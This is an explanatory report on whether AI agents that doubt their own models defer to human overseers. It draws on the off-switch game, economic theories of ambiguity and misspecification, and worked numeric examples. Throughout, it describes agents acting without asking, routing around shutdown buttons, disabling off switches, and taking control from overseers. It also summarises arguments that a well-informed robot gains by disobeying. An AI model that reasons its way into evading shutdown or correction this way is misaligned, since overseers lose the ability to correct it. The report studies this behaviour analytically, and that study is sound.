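# Do agents that fear their own model is wrong defer to human oversight?

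## What does the agent choose between, and what does it doubt?

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, such as booking travel, editing software or moving stock around a warehouse. Under human oversight, a person called the overseer can approve or block the actions the agent proposes. The overseer is there because the agent may be wrong about the world or about what people want. A capable agent can know this about itself, just as people know that some of their beliefs are false without knowing which. What does it do with that knowledge if it can also get past the overseer?

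In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Later writers doubted this would be so easy. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, since it achieves nothing when it is off. As Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, put it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The argument applies even to an agent with no survival instinct, as long as it maximises expected utility (the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability) and doesn't doubt its own goal.

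An agent that "fears" its model is wrong chooses by a rule that gives weight to that possibility. The word "fears" is shorthand and implies nothing about feelings. Control engineers have worked on such rules for decades, and economists have since adapted them to problems such as climate policy. AI researchers have mostly studied oversight with a simpler kind of agent, and their standard model is a good place to start.

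### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) reduces the problem to one human, one robot and one action. The action is worth some amount U to the human. The robot aims only to maximize the human's utility, but it does not know U and has only a probability distribution over its possible values.

The robot moves first and has three options. It can act without asking, in which case the human has no say. It can defer, which means proposing the action and letting the human's verdict stand. Or it can shut itself down, an outcome that counts as zero. The payoffs depend on what the human would decide:

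| The agent's choice | Human would approve | Human would block |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | U | U |
| Defer | U | 0 |
| Shut itself down | 0 | 0 |

Suppose first that the human is rational in the narrow sense that she approves the action when U is zero or more and blocks it when U is negative. The robot's expectation about U has two parts. The expected gain, G, is the sum of each positive value of U times its probability. The expected loss, L, is the same sum for the negative values, with the sign dropped. Acting without asking is worth G − L, and shutting down is worth 0. Deferring is worth G, because the human allows every gain and stops every loss. Deferring therefore beats acting by L and beats shutting down by G, so its lead over the better of the two is the smaller of G and L.

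Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main theorem states that, with a rational human, deferring is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Even a robot that is 99 per cent sure the action is good gains by deferring, though the gain is small.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an everyday example from Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice into an expensive hotel. As far as Rob can tell, the booking is worth anything between −40 and 60 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking outright is worth the midpoint, 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice says yes, and in those cases the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The difference of 8 is L, which is the 40 per cent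 chance that Alice dislikes the booking times the average loss of 20 when she does.

Rob gains from deferring only because Alice's answer depends on what the hotel is worth to her. If a coin toss cancelled the booking half the time instead, deferring would be worth 5, less than the 10 Rob gets by simply booking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot shut down by lightning. The robot has no reason to welcome this, because lightning is no more likely to strike when the plan is bad. A human who presses the switch, however, gives the robot information about the plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected value of a choice.

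If the robot is certain of U, asking the human has no advantage, because the robot already knows what a rational human would say. If there is any chance that the human would get it wrong, asking is worse than not asking. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where nobody would want the car to offer the toddler an off switch. They concede in a footnote that certainty about the human's preferences is not quite enough to remove the advantage of asking, because the human may know a fact about the world that the robot lacks.

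Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the robot's uncertainty in a version where it gets a noisy reading of the customer's preferences. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted, not when it was as unsure as possible. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but do less useful work, and this tradeoff got worse as the number of actions to choose from went up.

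### Three kinds of not knowing

Rob does not know what the hotel is worth to Alice, but trusts the range of possible values and the odds within it. Economists would call that risk, and they distinguish it from two harder conditions. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) sets out the distinction, following a 2016 paper by Lars Peter Hansen and Massimo Marinacci.

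Under risk, the decision-maker has a single probability model and accepts it; only the outcome is open. Think of a patient whose surgeon says that an operation succeeds nine times in ten. The patient believes the figure and wonders only about being the tenth. Under ambiguity there are several models, one of which is right, and no trusted odds over them. Now a second surgeon puts the figure at six in ten, and the patient is sure that one of the two is right but has no idea which. Under misspecification the truth may lie outside the whole set of models. Both surgeons have misread the scan, say, and the patient has a condition that neither has thought of. (The experts come from Aydogan, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Three layers of uncertainty*, who give as one case experts who disagree about the chance of a disease and may all be mistaken.)

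Ambiguity may not reduce to risk, so the patient may have reason not to put even odds on the two surgeons and carry on with seven and a half in ten. The classic argument for this is a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but the same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of odds fits both choices, because the first implies that red is likelier than black and the second implies the opposite. These people seem to prefer bets whose odds they know. Formenti holds that this is a defensible way to choose when the stakes are high, and not merely a common mistake. Someone who thinks that a rational agent must always have one set of odds will disagree, and that disagreement bears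 directly on how to build an AI agent.

In Ellsberg's urn, people know that the number of black balls is between 0 and 60. Misspecification has no such known limits, which makes it hard to study. Aydogan and colleagues report what they believe is the first laboratory test of how people respond to it. They had 125 students bet on the colour of a card from various decks. In one deck, the share of black cards was either P or Q per cent, with even odds. In another it was P or Q with unknown odds, and in a third it was probably P or Q but could be something else. On average, the students gave up 8.4 per cent of their expected payoff to avoid the unknown odds, and a further 5.3 per cent to avoid the possibility of something else. A follow-up with professionals who deal with risk supported the same distinction. These results show that doubt about whether the model is right can affect people's choices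 beyond the effect of unknown odds, but they aren't evidence about machines.

In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025) consider a policy-maker who must set climate policy using a handful of climate models. Each model has scientific support but is a simplification, so the policy-maker has good reason to think that none is exactly right. Averaging the models or choosing the most pessimistic one does not address this worry, because both methods rely only on the models in the set. In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent distinguish, in statistical terms, between doubt about the weights placed on the models and doubt about the models themselves.

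Rob can face all three. With a trusted range from −40 to 60, Rob faces risk. Rob faces ambiguity if there are two possible models of Alice, one thrifty and one who likes her comforts, and no basis for odds between them. Rob's models are misspecified if both consider only price and comfort, while the real Alice would refuse the hotel because a former employer owns it. No reweighting of thrift against comfort would uncover this problem, but Alice would say no at once. The most natural reason to expect an agent worried about misspecification to value a human's verdict is that the human may be reacting to something for which the agent has no variable.

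In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game, the robot is unsure of U but sure of its probabilities, including its model of how the human decides, so their proofs don't cover an agent that fears its model is wrong. They name model misspecification as a subject for future work and suggest looking for robot policies that are robust across a class of possible humans, rather than assuming one. Little published work has since combined the off-switch game with economists' theory of misspecification.

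### A small example with numbers

The following example combines the two in the simplest form. It is original to this report but closely related to the off-switch game.

An action yields +10 if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and shutting down yields 0. The agent's model assigns probability p to the action being good. The overseer blocks a good action with probability ε (epsilon, the error rate) and approves a bad one with the same probability.

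Acting without asking is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), which comes to 10(2p − 1).

If the agent defers, a good action gets through with probability 1 − ε and a bad one with probability ε. A blocked action is worth 0. The expected value of deferring is therefore 10p(1 − ε) − 10(1 − p)ε, which simplifies to 10(p − ε).

Deferring is at least as good as acting when the overseer's error rate ε is no higher than 1 − p, the chance that the action is bad. It is at least as good as shutting down when ε is no higher than p, the chance that the action is good. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore defers only if both conditions hold. They always hold if the overseer never errs, as in the off-switch theorem, and they can't both hold if the overseer errs more than half the time.

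With an error rate of 12 per cent the values look like this:

| Agent's probability that the action is good (p) | Act without asking | Defer | Shut down | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −9 | −0.7 | 0 | Shut down |
| 0.30 | −4 | 1.8 | 0 | Defer |
| 0.50 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 | Defer |
| 0.80 | 6 | 6.8 | 0 | Defer |
| 0.88 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 0 | Act or defer (tie) |
| 0.90 | 8 | 7.8 | 0 | Act without asking |
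| 0.99 | 9.8 | 8.7 | 0 | Act without asking |

When p = 0.9 and ε = 0.12, acting is worth 8 and deferring 7.8, so the agent acts without asking. The difference of 0.2 comes from the actions the overseer would block. The overseer would wrongly block a good action 10.8 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.12), which lowers the value of deferring by 1.08, and would rightly block a bad one 8.8 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.88), which raises it by 0.88. This case is useful to keep in mind because the margin is so small that a slight change in how the agent handles doubt can change its choice.

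The same figures illustrate Neth's point that deferring is more than learning. If the overseer refuses, the agent should still think it about 55 per cent likely that the action is good, because wrong refusals (10.8 per cent) are more common than right ones (8.8 per cent). If it were free to hear the answer and then do as it liked, it would go ahead, and asking would not leave it worse off. Deferring leaves it 0.2 worse off because it has to accept a refusal that it thinks is probably a mistake. So an agent can be willing to consult a human but not to obey one, and only willingness to obey gives the human any power.

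The agent's model contains two numbers that might be wrong, the chance p that the action is good and the overseer's error rate, and the errors considered here favour opposite choices. If p is really 0.8 rather than 0.9, then acting is worth 6 and deferring 6.8, so the agent should have deferred. If p is right but the overseer errs 20 per cent of the time rather than 12, then deferring is worth only 7 and would have been a larger mistake than the agent supposed. An agent that fears its model is wrong therefore has a reason to defer if it mostly doubts its own judgement of the action, but a reason not to if it mostly doubts the overseer.

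### Getting round one decision, and taking control for good

In the off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define "act without asking" as any action that bypasses oversight, such as disabling the off switch. This broad definition is harmless in a game with a single decision, because nothing comes afterwards. When there are further decisions, it fails to distinguish bypassing oversight once from taking control, which lastingly removes the human's power to overrule the agent. An assistant that books a hotel without asking Alice has bypassed her once, but she can still overrule it tomorrow. It would take control if it locked her out of her own account.

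Later models have the agent choose repeatedly and deal mainly with a milder form of oversight. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the agent chooses between "play" (act on its own) and "ask", and the original off-switch game is a special case. Tong's *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) uses the same two moves. The human cannot override a "play", but it does not weaken her position in the next round, and a shutdown lasts only one round.

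Tong's main example also shows that how often an overseer errs depends partly on what she takes the robot's question to mean, which the small example above ignores by fixing ε. A warehouse robot is about to make a fast grab from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is failing and that the load will topple, but the floor operator cannot see this. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30 per cent, so she values the grab at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 on average and would approve it even if the robot asked. Asking also lowers the payoff by 100, and in this model the robot cannot simply drop the plan. Since it expects no correction, it goes ahead without asking, and the load falls. The loss disappears if the operator treats the request itself as a warning.

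Taking control increases both what the agent can gain and what it can lose. In the earlier example, with p = 0.9 and ε = 0.12, an agent whose figures are right gains an average of 0.2 more by acting once without asking than by deferring. If it removes the overseer and acts on the same figures a hundred times, it gains 20. But if its model is wrong and only 60 per cent of these actions are good, acting is worth 2 each time and deferring is worth 4.8. The agent then loses an average of 2.8 per action, or 280 over a hundred actions, and nobody can stop it. These figures also assume that the attempt to remove the overseer succeeds. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report on training AI systems to dislike gambles, treats a takeover as a gamble in which an agent that fails can lose everything it would have had by cooperating.

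An agent can cause lasting harm without taking lasting control. Neth uses an example from Russell in which a plan to stop climate change turns the sky orange forever. An agent that carried out this plan without asking would bypass one human decision. People would keep every power of veto they had, but the sky would stay orange.

### Two opposite expectations

One view is that an agent that doubts its own model will treat oversight as a safeguard. The agent knows that its model may be missing something, and that the overseer may make different mistakes. If it lets her verdict stand, she will wrongly block a few good actions, but she can also stop bad ones that the agent could not recognise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take a similar view, concluding that agents unsure of their utility function have an incentive to accept human oversight and even to seek it out.

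The other view is that doubt will make the agent seek control. An old version of this idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on superintelligence. *Superintelligence 12*, an online summary of one chapter, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. The agent doesn't stop at ten, because it can always use more resources to become a little more certain that there really are ten. For such an agent, a human veto would be one more thing that could go wrong. Forethought raises the worry about cautious agents in particular. A successful takeover would let such an agent push the probability of catastrophe towards zero and leave it less exposed to the unpredictable knock-on effects of its actions. Forethought presents this as an objection to its own proposal and thinks it has an answer.

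In both views, the agent is guarding against a risk. They differ over which risk, which in the small example depends on whether the agent distrusts p more than ε. They also differ over whether taking control is as safe as the agent thinks, since its model of a takeover may be as faulty as the rest of its model. Shutting down is a third way to be careful. Its payoff in the example is 0 whichever model is true, and an agent that trusts neither itself nor its overseer may settle for that.

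## Does averaging over many models make an agent defer?

The simplest way to handle several models is to weight each one by its probability, work out what every option is worth under each, and choose the option with the highest weighted average. This is called model averaging, and it is how an agent that maximises expected utility deals with doubt. Including a pessimistic model lets the agent allow for being wrong, but averaging removes most of the resulting caution.

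### Only the averages count

In the earlier example, p is the chance that the action is good and ε is the overseer's error rate. Acting without asking is worth 10(2p − 1), and deferring is worth 10(p − ε). Both formulas are linear in p and ε, so averaging either one over many models gives the same result as applying it to the average p and the average ε. An agent that averages over ten models therefore makes the same choice as an agent with one model that uses those average values.

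With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.12, the agent with a single model acts without asking. Suppose a second agent is unsure which of two models is right. The action is certain to be good under one model and has a 50 per cent chance of being good under the other. The overseer errs 12 per cent of the time under both.

| Model | Weight | Act without asking | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action certainly good (p = 1) | 0.8 | 10 | 8.8 |
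| Action a coin toss (p = 0.5) | 0.2 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Weighted average | | 8 | 7.8 |

The second agent thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its confidence in the action is baseless. It still acts without asking, and it favors acting by 0.2, the same margin as the first agent.

Doubt changes the agent's choice only if it changes an average. Suppose the first agent gives 5 per cent weight to a new model in which only 30 per cent of such actions are good. The average p falls to 0.87, which makes acting worth 7.4 and deferring 7.5, so the agent defers. But if the overseer in that new model is also wrong half the time, the average error rate rises to 13.9 per cent. Deferring is then worth 7.31, less than the 7.4 from acting, so the agent goes back to acting alone.

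If a bad action in the example lost 50 instead of 10, the value of deferring would also depend on whether the overseer tends to be careless in the same models in which the agent is wrong. The agent would then need to average the product of p and ε as well. It would still only take a weighted sum of values, with no penalty for disagreement among its models.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) give the nearest published result in *Should Robots be Obedient?* In their model, a human gives a robot a series of orders, and the robot learns what she wants from the orders and decides each time whether to obey. They prove that, when each round is independent of the last, the best robot acts on the mean of the preferences it considers possible, weighted by their probabilities given her orders so far, and that the spread of those preferences around the mean doesn't affect what it does.

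This is consistent with the off-switch theorem, in which the robot defers because it is uncertain about the payoff, which the human can see and the robot can't. If Rob thinks the hotel is worth anything from −40 to 60 to Alice, asking her gains him 8. If the range were only −10 to 30, the average would still be 10, but asking would gain him just 1.25, because Alice would have fewer and smaller losses to prevent. When models disagree about the odds, by contrast, averaging merges them into one set of odds, and the agent values the overseer's answer using those odds.

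An agent can also average too early. If Rob replaces the whole range of payoffs with its midpoint and treats that number as a fact, he no longer has a reason to ask. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider a boundedly rational human, who sometimes picks the worse of two options, especially when they are close. They prove that a robot with no uncertainty about her utility never does best by deferring to her. If the robot is uncertain, deferring may or may not be best.

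Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations. In each, a robot saw 30 noisy choices by a simulated human, estimated her utility from them, and chose whether to act, defer or do nothing. They compared four estimation methods. The robot that kept only a single best estimate never deferred. The three that kept a spread of possibilities all deferred some of the time, and differed little even though some approximated the spread quite crudely. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid models that give only point predictions. They add that if asking carries any penalty, a robot with no uncertainty won't defer even to a perfectly rational human. Their longer paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), repeats the theorem and describes the robot's refusal to defer as avoiding human supervision.

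### How good does the overseer have to be?

A robot that keeps its uncertainty will still refuse to defer if the overseer errs too often. Acting without asking is worth G − L, where G is the expected gain and L is the expected loss. An overseer with error rate ε approves good actions with probability 1 − ε and bad ones with probability ε, so deferring is worth G(1 − ε) − Lε. Deferring is better than acting when ε is below L/(G + L). For Rob's original hotel, G is 18 and L is 8, so he should ask Alice even if she gives the wrong answer 30 per cent of the time.

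Neth next considers a more confident Rob, who believes the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking outright is worth 40. If Alice's answers are always right, deferring to her is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob defers, but gains only 0.5. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, whether the right answer is yes or no, deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 × (1 − ε) − 0.1 × 5 × ε = 40.5 − 41ε. This drops below 40 once ε passes about 1.2 per cent, so at an error rate of 2 per cent Rob books without asking.

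Alice's answers might mislead Rob because the line is noisy and he mishears a yes as a no. Neth thinks the deeper problem is that people lie about what they want, sometimes to themselves and sometimes for strategic reasons. If designers built Rob to ignore this possibility, he would have a false picture of human psychology and would do badly at any task that depends on understanding people, such as playing the board game Diplomacy. An error rate of 1.2 per cent may seem too high for a simple question about a hotel, but Neth replies that the same thing happens at any error rate above zero if Rob is confident enough to begin with.

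So whether Rob defers depends on his prior, the probabilities he starts with. Neth thinks this undermines the purpose of the off-switch game. Researchers made the robot uncertain because nobody knows how to write down a reward function that captures what people want. If the robot always deferred, an imperfect specification would do less harm. But a prior over human preferences is presumably just as hard to write down, and once human answers can mislead, a robot with a strange prior may overrule people for reasons that look terrible to everyone else. Neth accepts that Rob may defer nearly all the time, but he doesn't find this very reassuring, because one failure could be irreversible and he sees no good argument that failures would be rare.

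Misleading answers aren't the only thing that can make an overseer's verdict less useful. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* by Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), the human is perfectly rational and shares the assistant's goal, but each knows something the other doesn't. An assistant has written code to delete some files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

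| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from its question. On version 1.0 she would lose 1 on average by saying yes, so she refuses. On version 2.0 she would gain 2, so she approves. The average payoff is 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She then knows that the code is modern whenever the assistant asks, and can approve it on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0. This raises the average payoff to 1.75, and Garber and colleagues prove that the pair can't do better.

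The obvious remedy is for the assistant to tell the human which type of code it has. If it can pass on everything it knows, always deferring is optimal again, and the payoff in this example rises to 2. But Garber and colleagues construct cases in which a partial remedy makes the assistant defer less often, either because the human gets better information or because the assistant can tell her somewhat more. In one of these cases, the human at first sees only the first digit of the version number, and the assistant always asks. When she can see the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to ask about one type of code and run the other without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but the human has a veto less often.

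These examples are set up so that the human is better off when the assistant acts alone. Garber and colleagues warn against being too reassured by this, because the payoffs may not represent everything she cares about. An assistant that bypasses her to maximise them may be maximising the wrong thing.

### Averaging over the wrong models

So far the agent's set of models has contained the truth. Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, looks at what happens when it doesn't. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot learns a human's goals from her behaviour.)

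Carey's system must choose between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path worth either 2 or −50, depending on a fact about the human's preferences that only she knows. The two cases are equally likely. A correctly programmed system listens to her because it can learn from her orders which case it is in. But there is a 10 per cent chance that the programmers have made a sign error, so that the system reads the −50 as +54. The faulty system is still unsure which case it is in, but it values the risky path at 2 or more in both, so nothing she tells it can make it prefer the safe path. In 5 per cent of runs the system is faulty and the risky path is actually worth −50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no run can be worth more than 2, the human's average result is negative whatever she does.

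A shutdown button doesn't help if the system decides for itself whether to obey it, because a faulty system sees no reason to obey. Carey then hard-codes obedience. The human can order the safe path and press the button if the system heads the other way, which gives her a payoff of 1 when the system is sound and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. This works until the system finds a route that avoids the button. A faulty system takes that route because it expects some presses to be mistakes and sees nothing to gain from being stopped.

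If the designers give Carey's system a very large reward for shutting down, it always shuts itself down and achieves nothing. If the reward exactly matches what the system would have earned by carrying on, it accepts the button when avoiding it would lower its reward by as little as 0.01, and avoids the button when doing so would raise its reward by the same amount.

The faulty system averages correctly over its uncertainty, but it is uncertain about the wrong thing. Carey argues that for uncertainty to guarantee obedience, a system would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is far beyond what anyone can compute. He thinks it would be safer to rely on one small module that obeys shutdown commands and that engineers can check thoroughly, so that safety doesn't depend on the whole prior being right.

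Errors in a robot's set of models don't always make it less obedient. Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which the robot had the wrong list of the features the human cared about. A robot with irrelevant extra features was more obedient than it would have been with the right list, and still did better than one that obeyed every order. A robot with features missing was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Rob is in this position if his model leaves out the former employer who owns the hotel. Milli and colleagues suggest that designers who want to err on the side of obedience should give the robot too many features rather than too few.

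They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys a first batch of orders unconditionally while checking whether its model can explain them. If it can't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In their simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't. Carey gives a case that the test would miss. Suppose a programming error makes the robot treat a better action and a worse one as the same action, and it always carries out the worse one. When the human asks for the better action, her order fits the robot's model perfectly, so the robot passes the test and goes on to act on its own.

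More experience doesn't necessarily correct such errors. In 1966, the statistician Robert Berk showed that, under fairly general conditions, an agent that keeps updating on evidence when none of its models is true becomes more and more certain of a false one. It settles on the model closest to the truth, in the sense of making the data least surprising on average.

Suppose the agent in the running example thinks that either 50 or 90 per cent of its proposals are good, and begins with even odds. In fact 75 per cent are good. At first its average p is 0.7, so it defers. This is the right choice, because at the true rate deferring is worth 6.3 and acting is worth 5. Suppose it later finds out how each proposal would have turned out. After 100 proposals, 75 of them good, the odds are about 47 to 1 in favour of the 90 per cent model. The average p is now about 0.89, so the agent stops deferring.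 It now gets 1.3 less per proposal, on average, than it would by deferring, and further evidence makes it more confident in the 90 per cent model. An outside statistician would soon see that neither model fits the data, but averaging doesn't reveal this because it compares the models only with each other.

Berk's result takes the data as given, but an agent that acts partly chooses which data it sees. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) study such an agent in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*. Their agent uses posterior sampling, which means that in each round it picks one model at random, with likelier models picked more often, and acts as if that model were true. With two wrong models and two actions, there are three possible outcomes. If one model fits better whatever the agent does, the agent comes to believe that one. The other two outcomes arise when the models recommend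 different actions. If each model fits better than the other under the action it recommends, the agent settles on one of them by chance. If each fits worse under that action, the agent switches between them forever. In their example, a firm choosing between a high and a low price may get stuck on the wrong one because its own sales figures keep confirming it, or it may keep changing its price although demand never changes.

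They don't discuss human oversight, but the first kind of trap is easy to imagine there. An agent that thinks its overseer is careless stops asking her, so it can't learn from her answers that she is careful.

### When there is nothing left to ask

Even an agent with good models may stop deferring once it has learned enough. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the *Problem of fully updated deference*. He starts with the argument for optimism about deference, in which an AI thinks that one of three very different goals is right and that people know which. If it sees its programmers reaching for the off switch, it concludes that it was pursuing the wrong goal and that people will better achieve the right one once it is off, so it lets them switch it off.

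This goes wrong when the AI can learn by staying on. Suppose the AI can score 40 by pursuing a compromise between the three goals, while people left to themselves would score 60. If those are the only options, the AI accepts being switched off. But if it can stay on and watch people first, it can learn which goal is right and then pursue it better than they could, scoring 90. Because it can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid the off switch even before it has learned anything.

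Designers might try to stop the AI from learning by making it believe that human behaviour reveals nothing about the right goal. Yudkowsky replies that this also removes the AI's reason to defer, because it was deferring only on the assumption that people act on the right goal. If some doubt remains that no evidence could settle, the AI will average over the possible goals and behave as if it had one fixed goal. This applies the linear rule from the running example to goals.

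Astral Codex Ten's blog post about the dispute, *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), describes an AI that announces it will cover the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is and might well ask, but it is certain that it should make paperclips.

Others have reached similar conclusions from the off-switch game itself. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that a robot with another source of the same information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) extend the game to 100 rounds. The robot proposes one of two actions and the human tells it to shut down. In a one-round game it would obey. With 99 rounds left, it does better to do nothing for one round and then propose the other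 action, because the human's answer told it only that the first one was bad. Freedman and Gleave's simple repair is to let the human say "wait" as well as "shut down". If she says "shut down" when she could have said "wait", the robot knows that nothing else it could propose is worth doing. The repair relies on her judging long plans correctly, and she is more likely to make mistakes about those than about single actions.

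Milli and colleagues argue that it can be good for a well-informed agent to stop deferring, again using the example of a child in a self-driving car. They prove that the best robot will always obey a human only if she never makes mistakes. If she does make mistakes, the robot gains by sometimes disobeying, and it eventually gains more the worse her judgement is. In the long run it follows her orders only when they are right. If an agent has learned what people want, they lose nothing when it stops deferring.

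The proof assumes that the robot's models are right. A reader's reply to Freedman and Gleave's post makes the same point about human error, saying that it does little harm if the robot knows exactly what kinds of mistakes people make, but is dangerous if the robot's model of people is wrong. Yudkowsky thinks the model will be wrong. As far as he can see, any prior that people now know how to write down would lead a fully informed AI to a goal far from what they want, and the AI would then resist their attempts to change it. Milli and colleagues are more hopeful about the long run, but they still want robots to lean towards obedience until the robots' models are much better.

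Model averaging can't by itself make an agent keep expecting its estimate to be too high, because an agent that expected this would lower the estimate until it no longer seemed too high. Yudkowsky suggests that a deferential agent would need to believe that its reasoning about its own goal will be wrong even after it has allowed for people's objections. He knows of no way to build such an agent.

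## When does planning for the worst model lead to deference?

An agent that averages over its models may give a pessimistic model too little weight to affect its choice. An agent that follows the maxmin rule ignores the weights. It works out what each option is worth under every model it takes seriously, then chooses the option whose lowest value is highest.

The averaging agent that gave a weight of 0.2 to a model in which its action was a coin toss still acted without asking. Under the maxmin rule, the same agent defers, because the coin-toss model is the worst one for both options, and in that model deferring is worth 3.8 and acting is worth 0. The agent would defer even if it gave the coin-toss model a probability of one in a million, as long as the model stayed in the set.

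### The rule and the bets behind it

The rule comes from the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), whose working paper *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* became a journal article in 1989. They begin with a version of Ellsberg's thought experiment that has two urns of 100 balls each. The first holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The second holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. People who can win $100 by guessing the colour of a drawn ball typically don't mind which colour they bet on, but they would rather bet on the first urn. As with Ellsberg's one-urn experiment, no single set of odds explains these choices.

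Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people know too little about the second urn to settle on one probability. They consider a set of probabilities instead, and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility. In symbols, the value of an option f is

V(f) = min E_P[u(f)], taken over every model P in C

where C is the ambiguity set, u(f) is the utility of the option's outcome, and E_P is the expected value if model P is true.

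In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) works through these bets with a range of probabilities. If the share of red balls in the second urn could be anything from 40 to 60 per cent, a $100 bet on red is worth $40, and so is a bet on black. Either bet on the first urn is worth $50. The rule also fits the usual choices with Ellsberg's 90-ball urn. It ranks red above black, because red has a known chance of one in three while black may have none. It ranks "black or yellow" above "red or yellow", because the first has a known chance of two in three while the second may have only one in three.

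Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent follows this rule, for some set of models, exactly when its preferences meet a short list of conditions. One condition, uncertainty aversion, is that an agent indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. If someone tosses a fair coin to choose which colour to bet on in the second urn, the chance of winning is a half whatever the urn holds. The mixture is therefore worth $50, although each bet alone is worth $40. People sometimes confuse this rule with minimax regret, which is a different worst-case rule.

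### Where the doubt lies

The following calculations, which are new but simple enough to check by hand, apply Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule to the running example. The agent has a range for p, the chance that the action is good, and a range for ε, the overseer's error rate. The first case allows every combination of p and ε from these ranges. The worst-case value of acting without asking is then 10(2p − 1) at the lowest p, and the worst-case value of deferring is 10(p − ε) at the lowest p and the highest ε.

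| What the agent doubts | Lowest p | Highest ε | Act without asking | Defer | Shut down | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0.12 | 8 | 7.8 | 0 | Act |
| Its own judgement | 0.7 | 0.12 | 4 | 5.8 | 0 | Defer |
| The overseer | 0.9 | 0.4 | 8 | 5 | 0 | Act |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | Act |
| Both, heavily | 0.4 | 0.5 | −2 | −1 | 0 | Shut down |

Lowering p by 0.1 reduces the value of acting by 2 but the value of deferring by only 1, because the overseer stops some of the extra bad actions. Raising ε by 0.1 reduces the value of deferring by 1 and doesn't change the value of acting. Whether the agent defers therefore depends partly on whether it doubts itself or the overseer, as it does under averaging.

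An agent that plans for the worst model defers under the same two conditions as an averaging agent, except that the lowest p and the highest ε replace the averages. With these values, deferring is at least as good as acting when p − ε ≥ 2p − 1, or equivalently ε ≤ 1 − p. It is at least as good as shutting down when ε ≤ p.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that five statistics determine the choice of an agent that maximises expected utility, whatever the agent believes and however irrational the human is. In this much simpler example, the maxmin agent's choice depends on two statistics.

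### When stopping does harm

So far we have assumed that shutting down is worth 0, but stopping can do harm. A system halfway through moving a hospital's patient records to a new database may do damage if it stops there. In the off-switch game, the human blocks an action by switching the robot off, so deferring is also riskier when shutdown is harmful.

If the agent doubts only itself, with p as low as 0.7 and ε at 0.12, the overseer blocks 34.8 per cent of its proposals in the worst case, 26.4 per cent rightly and 8.4 per cent wrongly. If shutdown is worth −8 instead of 0, the value of deferring falls from 5.8 to 5.8 − 0.348 × 8, or about 3.0. Acting is still worth 4, so the agent no longer defers, even though the overseer is just as accurate. The agent stops deferring when the value of shutdown falls below about −5.2.

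The agent may also be unsure how much harm shutdown would do, and planning for the worst can then make it less deferential than averaging would. Suppose it thinks shutdown could be worth anything from −8 to 0. Under the maxmin rule, it assumes −8 and acts without asking. An agent with the same p and ε that used an average of −4 would value deferring at 4.4 and would still defer.

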